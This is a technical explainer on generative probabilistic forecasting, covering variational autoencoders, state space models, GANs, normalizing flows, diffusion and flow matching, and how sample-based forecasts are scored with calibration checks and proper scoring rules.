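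For the café with normal L, the integral gives a normal distribution with variances of 5 and covariances of 4. With a neural network as decoder, the integral generally has no formula. Averaging p(y | z, c) over random draws from the prior works in principle, but most draws contribute almost nothing. In the café example, a hundred days of sales narrow L down to a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the right value is near the middle of the prior, only 8% of prior draws land within 0.2, or two standard deviations, of it. With ten such latents, about one draw in 100 billion is that close on all ten.

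A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids the integral with a second network, the encoder. During training, the encoder receives the context and the actual future, and outputs a simple distribution q(z | y, c) over the latent values that probably produced that future. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over q:

log p(y | c) = log E_q[ p(y | z, c) p(z | c) / q(z | y, c) ].

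The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Moving the log inside gives

log p(y | c) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | z, c) ] − KL( q(z | y, c) ‖ p(z | c) ).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the future from the encoder's latents. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes moving q away from the prior, which is the only distribution over the latents that the model has when it forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence of q from the true posterior p(z | y, c). *Semi-Implicit Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives this identity for models with a latent at every step.

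If the café sells 3 above plan on its first day, log p(y) is −2.62, and the true posterior of L is normal with mean 2.4 and variance 0.8. An encoder that outputs this posterior gets −1.50 for the first term and a penalty of 1.12, so the bound is −2.62, equal to log p(y). An encoder that output the prior regardless of the outcome would give a bound of −7.42.

Training adjusts all the networks together to raise the bound. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the latent is computed as z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal, so that gradients can pass through the random draw.

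Forecasting does not use the encoder, since the future is unknown. Drawing a path takes four steps:

1. Compute the parameters of the prior from the context.
2. Draw z from the prior.
3. Decode z into a distribution for each future step.
4. Draw a value from each of these distributions.

Leaving out the last step makes the forecast too narrow. If a model returned the decoder's means, every café path would be a flat line at height L, with no day-to-day changes. The variance of each day would be 4 instead of 5, and a nominal 80% interval would cover about 75% of outcomes. The variance of the weekly total would change little, from 203 to 196.

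### A latent at every step

In a recurrent network like DeepAR, the only randomness comes from the output distribution. In *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015) argued that this works poorly for signals such as speech, which vary a lot but contain little noise, because the network must turn tiny differences in its last output into large differences in its state. Their variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) adds a VAE at each step. The state determines the prior for a new latent variable, the latent and the state together determine the distribution of the next value, and both the latent and the value then update the state.

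Sampling from a VRNN is exact, but training maximizes a sum of stepwise lower bounds, so its likelihood is known only as a bound or an estimate. On 300 hours of speech by one speaker, Chung and colleagues report an average log-likelihood of 3,539 for a recurrent network with a Gaussian output, 7,413 for one with a mixture of Gaussians, and at least 9,223 for a VRNN with a Gaussian output. The VRNN also beat the mixture network on the other three speech datasets, but scored slightly lower on handwriting, with an estimated 1,354 against 1,358. Latent variables therefore helped most on speech, which has the kind of structure they were meant to model. None of the five datasets is a forecasting benchmark, and the VRNN still generates one step at a time.

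### State space models with an exact likelihood

The integral does have a formula if the latent evolves linearly and all the noise is normal. A linear-Gaussian state space model has a latent state l(t), which may hold a level and an adjustment for each day of the week:

l(t) = F l(t−1) + g × noise,  y(t) = a·l(t−1) + b + σ × noise.

The Kalman filter computes the distribution of the state by alternating between a prediction and a correction. When the café sells 3 above plan, the correction adds 4/5 of this difference to the estimate of L, moving it from 0 to 2.4, and cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8. The corrected distribution is the exact posterior. The filter also gives the density of each new observation given the earlier ones, and the product of these densities is the exact likelihood.

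ARIMA and exponential smoothing fit this framework. *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, 2018) keeps the equations but uses a recurrent network to set F, g, a, b and σ at every step from information such as the hour of the day. All series share the network's weights. Given the parameters it sets for a series, the likelihood, the posterior of the state and the joint forecast are all exact, and the joint forecast is a multivariate normal distribution. The network runs over the horizon once, however many paths the user wants, while DeepAR has to run again for each path. If an observation is missing, the filter skips the correction.

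The deep state space model assumes normal outputs and linear dynamics, and it treats different series as independent given their known inputs. Its built-in seasonal structure helps when the training history is short. With two weeks of hourly electricity data from 370 customers, it had a 90% quantile loss of 0.050 over the next seven days, compared with 0.101 for exponential smoothing and 0.147 for DeepAR. With three weeks of road-traffic data, DeepAR did better, at 0.096 against 0.113. On monthly tourism data, exponential smoothing was the best of four methods and the deep state space model was the worst.

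De Bézenac, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Normalizing Kalman Filters for Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, removed the assumption of normal outputs without losing exactness. Their model passes the Gaussian output, including its noise, through an invertible network f, called a normalizing flow. Inverting f recovers the Gaussian value behind each observation, so the ordinary Kalman filter can run on these values. The likelihood needs only a correction for how much f stretches or compresses the scale. For example, if f is the exponential function, the filter runs on log y and the correction is a factor of 1/y. The noise must enter before f because otherwise an observation would not determine a single Gaussian value, and the formulas would fail.

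De Bézenac and colleagues scored the forecasts by adding up all the series in a dataset and applying the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to the sum. CRPS measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, so lower scores are better.

| Dataset | No flow | One flow per series | Joint flow | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Solar power | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
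| Electricity | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Wikipedia | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.127 |
| Traffic | 0.123 | 0.102 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

The version without a flow is the deep state space model. On electricity and Wikipedia data, most or all of the improvement came from letting each series have a non-normal distribution, while on solar data it came from modelling the series jointly. DeepAR's much better score on traffic shows that an exact likelihood does not make up for a model that fits the data poorly. The experiment also included a Kalman VAE, which puts a VAE on top of a linear state space model and has to approximate its likelihood. Its error on electricity was 0.051, three times that of the joint flow, while on traffic the two had about the same error. This is some evidence for exact inference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

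### Many series from a few latents

Latent variables can link different series as well as different days. To describe how the sales of 1,000 products move together on one day, a retailer would have to estimate 500,500 variances and covariances. A few hidden series that influence all the products can capture much of this joint movement with far fewer numbers. Earlier methods of this kind found the hidden series by linear compression and could not model distributions. In *Temporal Latent Auto-Encoder*, Nguyen and Quanz (2021) compress the data with a nonlinear network, forecast the hidden series with a probabilistic model and decode the result, training all the parts together. They report gains of up to 50% on some standard metrics. Such a model is easy to sample from, but with a nonlinear decoder the density of the observed series generally has no formula. Compression can also discard variation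 specific to one product.

### One draw for the whole horizon

More recent designs use latents mainly for speed. *TARFVAE* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) samples in a single pass. One network computes a Gaussian prior from the context, and a decoder maps each draw to the entire horizon. During training, a normalizing flow reshapes the encoder's Gaussian draws so that they can match a skewed or many-peaked posterior, which can narrow the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Forecasting uses neither the encoder nor the flow. Generating 200 samples of 720 time steps took 3.2 milliseconds. For models that refine noise over many steps, Wei and colleagues cite times from an earlier paper that range from 22 milliseconds to 6.7 seconds.

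TARFVAE had the lowest CRPS in 27 of 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, compared with published results from the ProbTS benchmark. Removing the flow raised the average absolute error of its median forecast by 3%, and removing both the flow and the latents raised it by 4.8%. However, the training objective assumes observation noise with a variance of 1, while the model's samples are the decoder's means with no noise added. The model therefore samples from a different distribution than the one whose likelihood it bounds, and all the spread in its forecasts comes from the latents. Wei and colleagues do not report coverage, so we cannot tell from their results whether the intervals are wide enough.

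*K²VAE* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the Kalman filter. It relies on Koopman theory, in which a suitable change of variables can make a nonlinear system linear. A network learns this change for blocks of the series, and a fitted matrix predicts each transformed block from the previous one. A learned version of the Kalman filter then refines the forecast and gives a mean and covariance matrix for the latent of each future block. The filter's formulas are exact only for the linear system that the networks construct. The training objective combines an ELBO with a penalty for errors in reconstructing the context.

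K²VAE's encoder receives only the context in both training and forecasting, and the model draws its latents from the encoder instead of the prior. In the café example, an encoder that does not receive the outcome draws a popularity unrelated to the real one. The expected squared error around such a draw is 5 plus the variance of the draw, so the random latent only adds error. The objective is highest when the decoder ignores the latent and treats the days as independent, each with a variance of 5. Every daily distribution would then be right, but the model would miss the dependence between days, and the variance of the weekly total would be 35 instead of 203. An ordinary VAE avoids this because its encoder receives the actual future during training.

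The published tests cannot show whether K²VAE loses dependence in this way, because they apply CRPS to each value separately. At a horizon of 720 steps, K²VAE had the best (lowest) average CRPS of the models tested on all nine datasets, although some of the leads were tiny, such as 0.294 against 0.295 on one dataset. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested their model against the other's. Of the seven datasets used in both papers, TARFVAE has the lower published CRPS at 720 steps on five and K²VAE on two. But the two papers also report different scores for the same older model on the same data, 0.353 and 0.304, so small differences between their results mean little.

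*Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (Marshanski, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) criticises latent-variable forecasters because they typically put the uncertainty into an initial state and let it spread, without modelling how it changes over the horizon. The paper's alternative also samples in one step, but it transforms noise directly into future values. It had the lowest CRPS in 13 of 17 ProbTS settings.

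### When the decoder ignores the latent

A VAE can also undergo posterior collapse, in which the decoder doesn't use the latent and the encoder outputs the prior whatever the data, making the KL penalty zero. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) explains that the VRNN is vulnerable because its decoder also receives the recurrent state, so the network can learn a purely deterministic path from one value to the next and bypass part or all of the latent.

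The ELBO can favour this outcome. An autoregressive decoder can learn the café's joint distribution from the earlier days alone, and its bound then equals the true log-likelihood. A model that uses the latent can do no better, and does worse if its encoder misses the true posterior at all. Another cause is a decoder variance that is fixed too high. If the true forecast variance of a single value is 0.5 and the decoder's is fixed at 1, the forecast is already too wide, and using the latent would widen it further. (Over a long horizon, a movement that many steps share can still make the latent worthwhile.)

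The harm from posterior collapse depends on the decoder. A collapsed VRNN is an ordinary autoregressive network and may still forecast well. If a model generates all steps in one pass and treats them as independent given the latent, collapse removes all dependence between them. If such a model returns only the decoder's means, all its samples are identical.

The standard remedies make the latent cheaper to use or harder to avoid:

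- **KL annealing** multiplies the penalty by a weight that rises from zero to one during training, so that the decoder starts relying on the latent before the full cost applies. The model can still collapse later.
- **Free bits** exempts a small amount of divergence from the penalty. The latent can then carry some information at no cost, but the objective is no longer the exact ELBO.
- **A weaker decoder** receives fewer of the previous values, or none, and so has to get shared information from the latent. This can reduce accuracy if recent values matter.
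- **A better encoder** narrows the gap to the true posterior, as the flow in TARFVAE aims to do. Learning the decoder's variance removes the problem of a variance fixed too high.

The deep state space model and the normalizing Kalman filter have no such gap, because they maximize the likelihood itself.

### Adversarial forecasters

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also turn random noise into data, but they train without a likelihood or a lower bound. In ForGAN, a forecaster from 2019, a generator G takes the context c and random noise z and outputs a possible next value. A second network, the discriminator D, receives the context and a value, and estimates the probability that the value is real. The two train against each other on

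min over G, max over D:  E[ log D(y, c) ] + E[ log( 1 − D(G(z, c), c) ) ].

If p is the true density and g the generator's, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + g). Against this discriminator, the generator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and g, which is zero only if they are equal. In theory, the generator therefore learns the whole predictive distribution without anyone specifying a formula for its density.

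In practice, the generator may produce only some of the possible futures, a failure known as mode collapse. For the machine that is equally likely to draw 0 or 100 kilowatts, suppose the generator always outputs 100. The best discriminator then assigns 100 a one-in-three chance of being real and 0 a probability of one. The generator can gain by switching entirely to 0, after which the discriminator adjusts and the cycle repeats. The forecast never includes both outcomes. Maximum likelihood would give this forecast an infinite loss, because half of the observed values would have zero probability, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.22 out of a maximum of 0.69.

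Forecasting data make the problem worse, since each context normally comes with only one real future. The discriminator therefore cannot easily detect a generator that ignores the noise and produces one plausible continuation per context. Training the generator on a proper score of its samples avoids adversarial training.

The available comparisons provide little evidence of how often adversarial forecasters lose diversity. Wei and colleagues compared 17 models, and the only adversarial one, PSA-GAN, had an average rank of 12.9. However, they ranked the models by the squared and absolute errors of point forecasts, which do not measure whether the samples cover the range of possible outcomes.

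## How do flows and diffusion models generate a future from noise?

Normalizing flows, diffusion models and flow matching start from noise with the same dimensions as the data, so generating 24 hourly values takes 24 noise values. A normalizing flow turns this noise into a future with one invertible function, while diffusion models and flow matching do it in many small steps.

### Normalizing flows

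The normalizing Kalman filter used a normalizing flow, an invertible function, to reshape its Gaussian output. Here f is the reverse function, which maps data x to noise z = f(x), where z has a standard normal distribution. To generate data, a computer draws z and applies the inverse of f. Each x comes from exactly one z, so its density has an exact formula, with no integral over latents. In one dimension, this change-of-variables formula is

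p(x) = p_Z( f(x) ) × | f′(x) |.

The second factor corrects for stretching, as in the Kalman filter. Suppose f is the logarithm and x is 2. Then z is 0.69, where the standard normal density is 0.314. The slope of the logarithm at 2 is ½, so a small interval around x is twice as wide as the matching interval around z. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is half of 0.314, or 0.157.

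For D variables the formula becomes

log p(x) = log p_Z( f(x) ) + log | det( ∂f/∂x ) |,

where ∂f/∂x is the D × D matrix of partial derivatives and the determinant measures how much f changes volumes. Computing a general determinant takes on the order of D³ operations, or about 900 million for 963 road sensors at a single time step. Flows therefore use functions whose determinant is cheap. A coupling layer, the building block of a flow called Real NVP, splits the variables into two groups, keeps group a and rescales and shifts group b:

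z_a = x_a,  z_b = x_b × exp( s(x_a) ) + t(x_a).

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks and need not be invertible. Group a passes through unchanged, so a computer can invert the layer by recalculating s and t from a, then subtracting t and dividing by exp(s). The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s.

If two series have values 1 and 3, and the networks output s = −0.69 and t = 0.5 from the first value, then z_b = 3 × e^−0.69 + 0.5 ≈ 2, and the log density is −1.42 − 2.92 − 0.69 = −5.03. Run in reverse, this layer makes the second series normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 whenever the first is 1. Stacking several layers and alternating which group is transformed produces skewed or many-peaked distributions. A masked autoregressive flow transforms each variable using all those before it. It can train on all the variables in parallel, but it has to generate them one at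 a time.

### Flows conditioned on the past

*Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows* (Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues, 2020) used a flow as the output distribution of an autoregressive network. A recurrent network or transformer summarizes the past in a vector h(t), and the flow's functions s and t take this vector as an extra input. The flow represents the joint distribution of all the series at one time step. Like DeepAR, the model generates a path step by step, inverting the flow on fresh noise each time.

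A continuous density fitted to counts can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. To prevent this, Rasul and colleagues added uniform noise between 0 and 1 to taxi and Wikipedia counts before training.

They tested the model on six datasets, ranging from 8 exchange rates to 2,000 Wikipedia pages, with horizons of 24 or 30 steps. Their main metric was the CRPS of the sum of all series, which can miss errors that cancel between series. On this metric, the version with a transformer and a masked autoregressive flow did better on all six datasets than a Gaussian copula model, which links the series through a normal distribution. On the CRPS of the individual series, the flow version did better on only two. Its advantage was therefore mostly in modeling how the series move together, not in forecasting each one.

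Flows have trouble modeling outcomes separated by a gap. An invertible, continuous function cannot split the noise distribution into separate pieces, so a flow for the machine that draws either 0 or 100 kilowatts must assign some probability to the values in between.

*Multi-scale Attention Flow for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) replaced the autoregressive loop over time with attention. *PaP-NF* (2026) still passes Gaussian noise through flow layers that depend on the context, but it treats the noise as a latent variable and drops the direct likelihood formulation.

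### Diffusion: adding noise and learning to remove it

In a diffusion model, a fixed procedure adds noise to real data in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse them. Let x₀ be the future values to forecast, in standardized units. The noising step is

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ ε,

with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution and βₙ a small constant chosen in advance. The index n counts noise levels, not time steps. Applying the step repeatedly gives a shortcut to any level:

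xₙ = √ᾱₙ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) ε,  where ᾱₙ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₙ).

If x₀ is 1.5, ᾱₙ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5, then xₙ = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. At the last level, xₙ is almost entirely noise.

For each training example, the computer picks a random level and random noise, mixes them with the data and gives the result to the network, along with the level and the context. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂, and training minimizes

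E ‖ ε − ε̂(xₙ, n, context) ‖².

In the example, the input is 0.9 and the target is −0.5. To forecast, the sampler draws pure noise for the highest level and works downwards with

xₙ₋₁ = [ xₙ − βₙ ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₙ) ] / √(1 − βₙ) + σₙ z,

where z is fresh standard normal noise, omitted at the last step, and σₙ² = βₙ(1 − ᾱₙ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₙ). If βₙ is 0.1 and the network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.9, the next value is 1.04 plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.28.

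Autoregressive point forecasters trained with squared error lose their variance because the mean minimizes that error. A denoiser's best output is also an average, over all the noise values that could have produced xₙ. But the sampler uses this average only to take a small step, then adds new noise and calls the network again, so different draws can end at different outcomes.

A diffusion model is also a latent-variable model. The noisy versions of the data are its latents, and the fixed noising procedure replaces the encoder. The training loss is a reweighted form of the evidence lower bound, so it gives a bound on the likelihood, not its exact value.

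### TimeGrad and CSDI

*Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Rasul, Seward and colleagues, 2021) introduced TimeGrad, which replaces the flow in the earlier design with a diffusion model. A recurrent network summarizes the past. At each time step, the model runs through all 100 noise levels to generate the values of all the series, which then update the recurrent state. A path of 24 steps takes 24 × 100 = 2,400 sequential denoiser calls.

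*CSDI* (Tashiro, Song and colleagues, 2021) was designed to fill gaps in data. It treats a forecast as a window whose missing values are all at the end, and denoises them together in 50 steps. Each layer of the network applies attention first along time and then across variables. To train the network, the researchers hid some of the observed values and had it recover them.

CSDI takes the observed values as input without adding noise to them. Earlier methods trained an unconditional diffusion model and added noise to the observations when sampling, which can destroy useful information. On hospital data with 10% of the observed values hidden, CSDI had a CRPS of 0.238, against 0.360 for an unconditional version.

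The table compares the models by the CRPS of the summed series. The classical column gives the best result listed in the 2020 flow paper for any classical model. These models are vector autoregressions, which extend ARIMA-type models to several series, and multivariate versions of exponential smoothing and GARCH.

| Dataset | Series | Best classical | Gaussian copula | Transformer flow | TimeGrad | CSDI |
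|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.006 | – |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.51 | 0.337 | 0.301 | 0.287 | 0.298 |
| Electricity | 370 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Traffic | 963 | 0.144 | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Taxi | 1,214 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| Wikipedia | 2,000 | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Diffusion brought its largest gains on traffic and taxi data. On solar and electricity data, TimeGrad's lead over the flow was no larger than the variation between training runs. Nguyen and Quanz's latent autoencoder scored 0.124 on solar data, far better than either diffusion model, but did poorly on Wikipedia data, scoring 0.241.

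The classical models' scores are uncertain because they vary between papers. The flow paper reports 0.144 on traffic and 0.524 on solar for a plain vector autoregression, while the TimeGrad paper reports 0.29 and 0.83 for the same type of model. Differences this large suggest that the scores depended heavily on how each team set up the models.

### TSDiff: conditioning after training

TimeGrad and CSDI receive the context during training. Kollovieh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Predict, Refine, Synthesize*, trained their model TSDiff on whole windows of single series without marking any part as context. It learns what windows of the series look like, and the context enters only during sampling. By Bayes' rule,

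∇ log p(x | context) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(context | x),

where x is the noisy window and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The denoiser supplies the first term, since its noise estimate is proportional to that gradient with the sign reversed. For the second term, TSDiff estimates the clean window in one step:

x̂₀ = ( xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) ε̂ ) / √ᾱₙ.

With the earlier numbers, this is (0.9 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1.5. TSDiff compares the context part of the estimate with the real context and shifts the whole window in the direction that reduces the mismatch. The future part of the finished window is the forecast.

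Kollovieh and colleagues measured the mismatch by either squared error or quantile loss, with different quantile levels for different samples. They tested both versions on eight univariate datasets, computing CRPS from 100 sampled paths. The quantile version did better than the squared-error version on all eight, and had the lowest or second-lowest CRPS of all the models on five. On electricity it scored 0.049, against 0.054 for DeepAR and 0.072 for exponential smoothing. On exchange rates TSDiff scored 0.011, worse than ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which both scored 0.008.

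One trained TSDiff model can handle any pattern of missing data, but its guidance is approximate. Chen and Wang point out that the guided samples are not guaranteed to follow the true conditional distribution. The generated context may also differ slightly from the real one, and a scale parameter controls how strongly the sampler pulls it toward the real values.

Another technique, classifier-free guidance, raises a similar problem. Su, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting*, give its formula as

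ε̂_guided = (1 + s) ε̂(xₙ, n, context) − s ε̂(xₙ, n, no context).

With s = 0, this is ordinary conditional sampling. A larger s gives the context more weight, but the samples then no longer come from the conditional distribution that the network learned. People generating images can choose s for how the result looks, but in a forecast, changing s changes the predicted probabilities.

### Flow matching

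Flow matching replaces the noising procedure with a straight line. Draw noise ε, take a real future y, and let τ run from 0 to 1:

x(τ) = (1 − τ) ε + τ y.

The velocity along this line is constant, y − ε. If the noise is −0.5 and the target is 1.5, the position at τ = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0 and the velocity is 2. A network receives the position, τ and the context, and training minimizes

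E ‖ v(x(τ), τ, context) − (y − ε) ‖².

To generate a future, the sampler starts from noise at τ = 0 and follows the learned velocity v in small steps, x ← x + v × Δτ, until τ = 1. This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation. All the randomness comes from the starting noise.

The training lines are straight, but the sampler's path is usually curved. Lines from many pairs of noise and data cross at the same point, and the network learns their average velocity there. Suppose the machine's two outcomes, 0 and 100 kilowatts, have standardized values of −1 and 1. At τ = 0, the position gives no information about the outcome, so the average velocity is 0 − ε. A single full step therefore takes any starting point to ε − ε = 0, or 50 kilowatts, which the machine never produces. With two half steps, a perfectly trained network would take a noise value of 0.5 to 73 kilowatts. With many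 small steps, positive noise ends near 100 and negative noise near 0. The number of steps therefore affects the forecast distribution as well as the running time.

TSFlow, which Marcel Kollovieh and others introduced in 2024, replaces independent starting noise with samples from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby or seasonally related times are correlated. Many time series are smooth or seasonal, so these samples resemble them more than jagged, independent noise does, and the network has less to change. TSFlow can also condition the Gaussian process on the context, so that the starting point is a rough forecast.

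Sundial, a pretrained forecaster from 2025, uses flow matching as its output layer. A transformer summarizes patches of the context in a vector. From this vector and noise, a small network computes the velocity that turns the noise into a block of future values. Sundial needs no value bins, unlike Chronos-T5, and no fixed distribution family, unlike Moirai. The large transformer runs once per block, and only the small network runs at every sampling step. *CoGenCast* also combines a transformer with flow matching, but it rearranges the attention of a pretrained language model to encode the context, then applies flow matching to the representations that the model generates.

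### Why sampling is slow, and how to shorten it

The steps of a diffusion or flow-matching sampler have to run in order, as they do in autoregressive models. Marshanski and colleagues found that Sundial, at its original setting of 50 steps, took an average of 387 milliseconds to generate 100 paths for one window, compared with 7.8 milliseconds for their own one-step model.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer noise levels. On electricity data, TimeGrad did almost as well with about 10 levels as with 100, which would cut a 24-step path from 2,400 calls to 240. Another option is a sampler that skips levels. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) estimates the clean data as TSDiff does, then mixes the same noise estimate back in at a lower level m:

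xₘ = √ᾱₘ x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₘ) ε̂.

From the earlier value of 0.9, a jump to a noise level with ᾱₘ = 0.96 gives 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.37. Su and colleagues note that DDIM works with an already trained diffusion model.

TSDiff offers a different shortcut. It starts from another model's forecast and improves it in 20 refinement steps. On electricity data, this lowered the CRPS of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season, from 0.069 to 0.050. But the result depends on the initial forecast. On solar data, refinement lowered the naive forecast's CRPS only from 0.512 to 0.480, while full sampling reached 0.358.

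Generating a forecast in only one or two steps usually requires different training. Rectified flow trains a second time, using pairs of noise samples and the outputs the first model generated from them. In the machine example, positive noise is now always paired with 100 kilowatts and negative noise with 0. The two groups of lines no longer cross, so a single step gives the right answer. Consistency models learn to jump from any point on a route directly to its end.

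Marshanski and colleagues' 2026 model, the Koopman Generative Operator, makes the route solvable by formula. One network converts noise and context into a latent vector u, which then evolves linearly, and another network converts the result into future values. For a linear system the endpoint is

u(1) = e^A u(0) + b,

where A and b are learned and e^A is the matrix exponential. The computer calculates e^A once and stores it, so sampling takes one matrix multiplication in place of dozens of network calls.

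The model is fast, but its training objective measures only the marginal distribution of each future value, not the dependence between steps. It compares samples with outcomes, and with each other, using absolute differences, separately for each value. The model's paths may therefore be suitable for daily quantiles but give a poor distribution for a weekly total. The model also processes each series separately.

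### How the families compare

| Model | Likelihood | Calls in sequence for 24 steps | Models dependence between series | Feeds generated values back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned flow with coupling layers | Exact | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| TimeGrad | Lower bound | 2,400 | Yes | Yes |
| CSDI | Lower bound | 50 | Yes | No |
| TSDiff | Lower bound | One per noise level | No | No |
| Sundial | Numerical integration | 50, after the transformer | No | Only between blocks |
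| Koopman Generative Operator | None | 1 | No | No |

A continuous version of the change-of-variables formula gives a flow-matching model's likelihood by tracking how the velocity field expands or contracts volumes along the path from noise to data. The same method works for diffusion models with a deterministic sampler. In both cases it requires many network evaluations, and errors in the numerical integration limit its accuracy.

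Models that feed their generated values back as inputs can extend a forecast to any length, but their errors can build up. CSDI avoids this by generating the whole horizon together, although its joint distribution can still be wrong. In Marshanski and colleagues' results on four electricity-transformer datasets, the average CRPS of TimeGrad, which feeds values back, was 16% higher than CSDI's over short horizons and 62% higher over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. Error build-up could explain the wider gap, but the two models also have different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

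The next table uses the same results to show how the early models compare as of late 2026. It averages the published CRPS values separately over eight datasets with horizons of 24 to 30 steps and over the seven long-horizon datasets that have results for every model. Most of the long horizons are 96 to 720 steps.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| TSDiff | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| TimeGrad | 0.18 | 0.35 |
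| Transformer flow | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| CSDI | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| K²VAE | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Koopman Generative Operator | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At short horizons, CSDI is still close to the newest models and had the best score on electricity. At long horizons, the early models are clearly worse than the newest ones. TSDiff may have scored poorly partly because the tests gave every model a short context. Its CRPS on short-horizon electricity was 0.111 in this comparison, more than twice the 0.049 in its own paper. The comparison includes no classical forecaster and, like the K²VAE tests, does not score the joint distribution.

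Marshanski and colleagues also ran Sundial without further training on six datasets, with only 96 past values as context. Sundial had a lower CRPS than the quantile forecaster Chronos-2 on two of the six.

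## How is a forecast made of samples scored?

The tables in the last part compared diffusion models, flows and classical models by CRPS. Scoring a probabilistic forecast is harder than scoring a point forecast, because the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is one number. If a model gives a stockout a 10% chance and the stockout happens, the model may still have been right, so judging its probabilities takes many forecasts and outcomes.

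### Calibration and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events forecast with 10% probability should happen about 10% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

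A useful forecast must be both sharp and calibrated. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value is perfectly sharp but usually wrong. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the day's outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, so 80% of outcomes fall inside each forecaster's 80% intervals. But the ideal forecaster's intervals are 2.56 wide and the climatological forecaster's are 3.62 wide, so the ideal forecaster is more useful.

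The standard check of calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT). If F is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast and y the outcome, the PIT value is

p = F(y),

the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. For a forecast made of samples, it is the share of draws at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are right, 30% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 30% quantile, and likewise for every other level. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. Departures from flatness show what is wrong:

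- A U shape means that outcomes land in the tails too often, so the forecasts are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
- A slope means bias. If the bars rise towards 1, the outcomes tend to be higher than forecast.

Coverage is a coarser version of the same check. The coverage of the 80% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.1 and 0.9. In the shop example, the true standard deviation for day 1 is 1. A forecaster who used 0.5 would get 48% coverage from an 80% interval, and one who used 2 would get 99%. Measuring coverage precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of an 80% coverage is 4 percentage points, and forecasts for neighbouring hours are rarely independent. *Beyond Accuracy* checks more of the distribution. For each of the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, it takes the gap between the stated level and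 the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile, then averages the nine gaps.

Wrong forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. The simulation included two more forecasters. One gives half its probability to the correct distribution and half to a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The other, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, randomly adds ½ to the mean, subtracts ½ from it, or raises the variance to 1.69. Every forecast from these two is wrong, but the errors cancel, so over 10,000 forecasts their histograms were as flat as the ideal forecaster's. Checking each horizon or situation separately, which the next part covers, can catch some of these errors.

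### Why honest forecasts minimize a proper score

Ranking models requires a single number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to forecast F when the outcome is y, so lower is better. It is *proper* if, whenever the outcomes Y really come from a distribution G,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly* proper if only the true distribution reaches that minimum.

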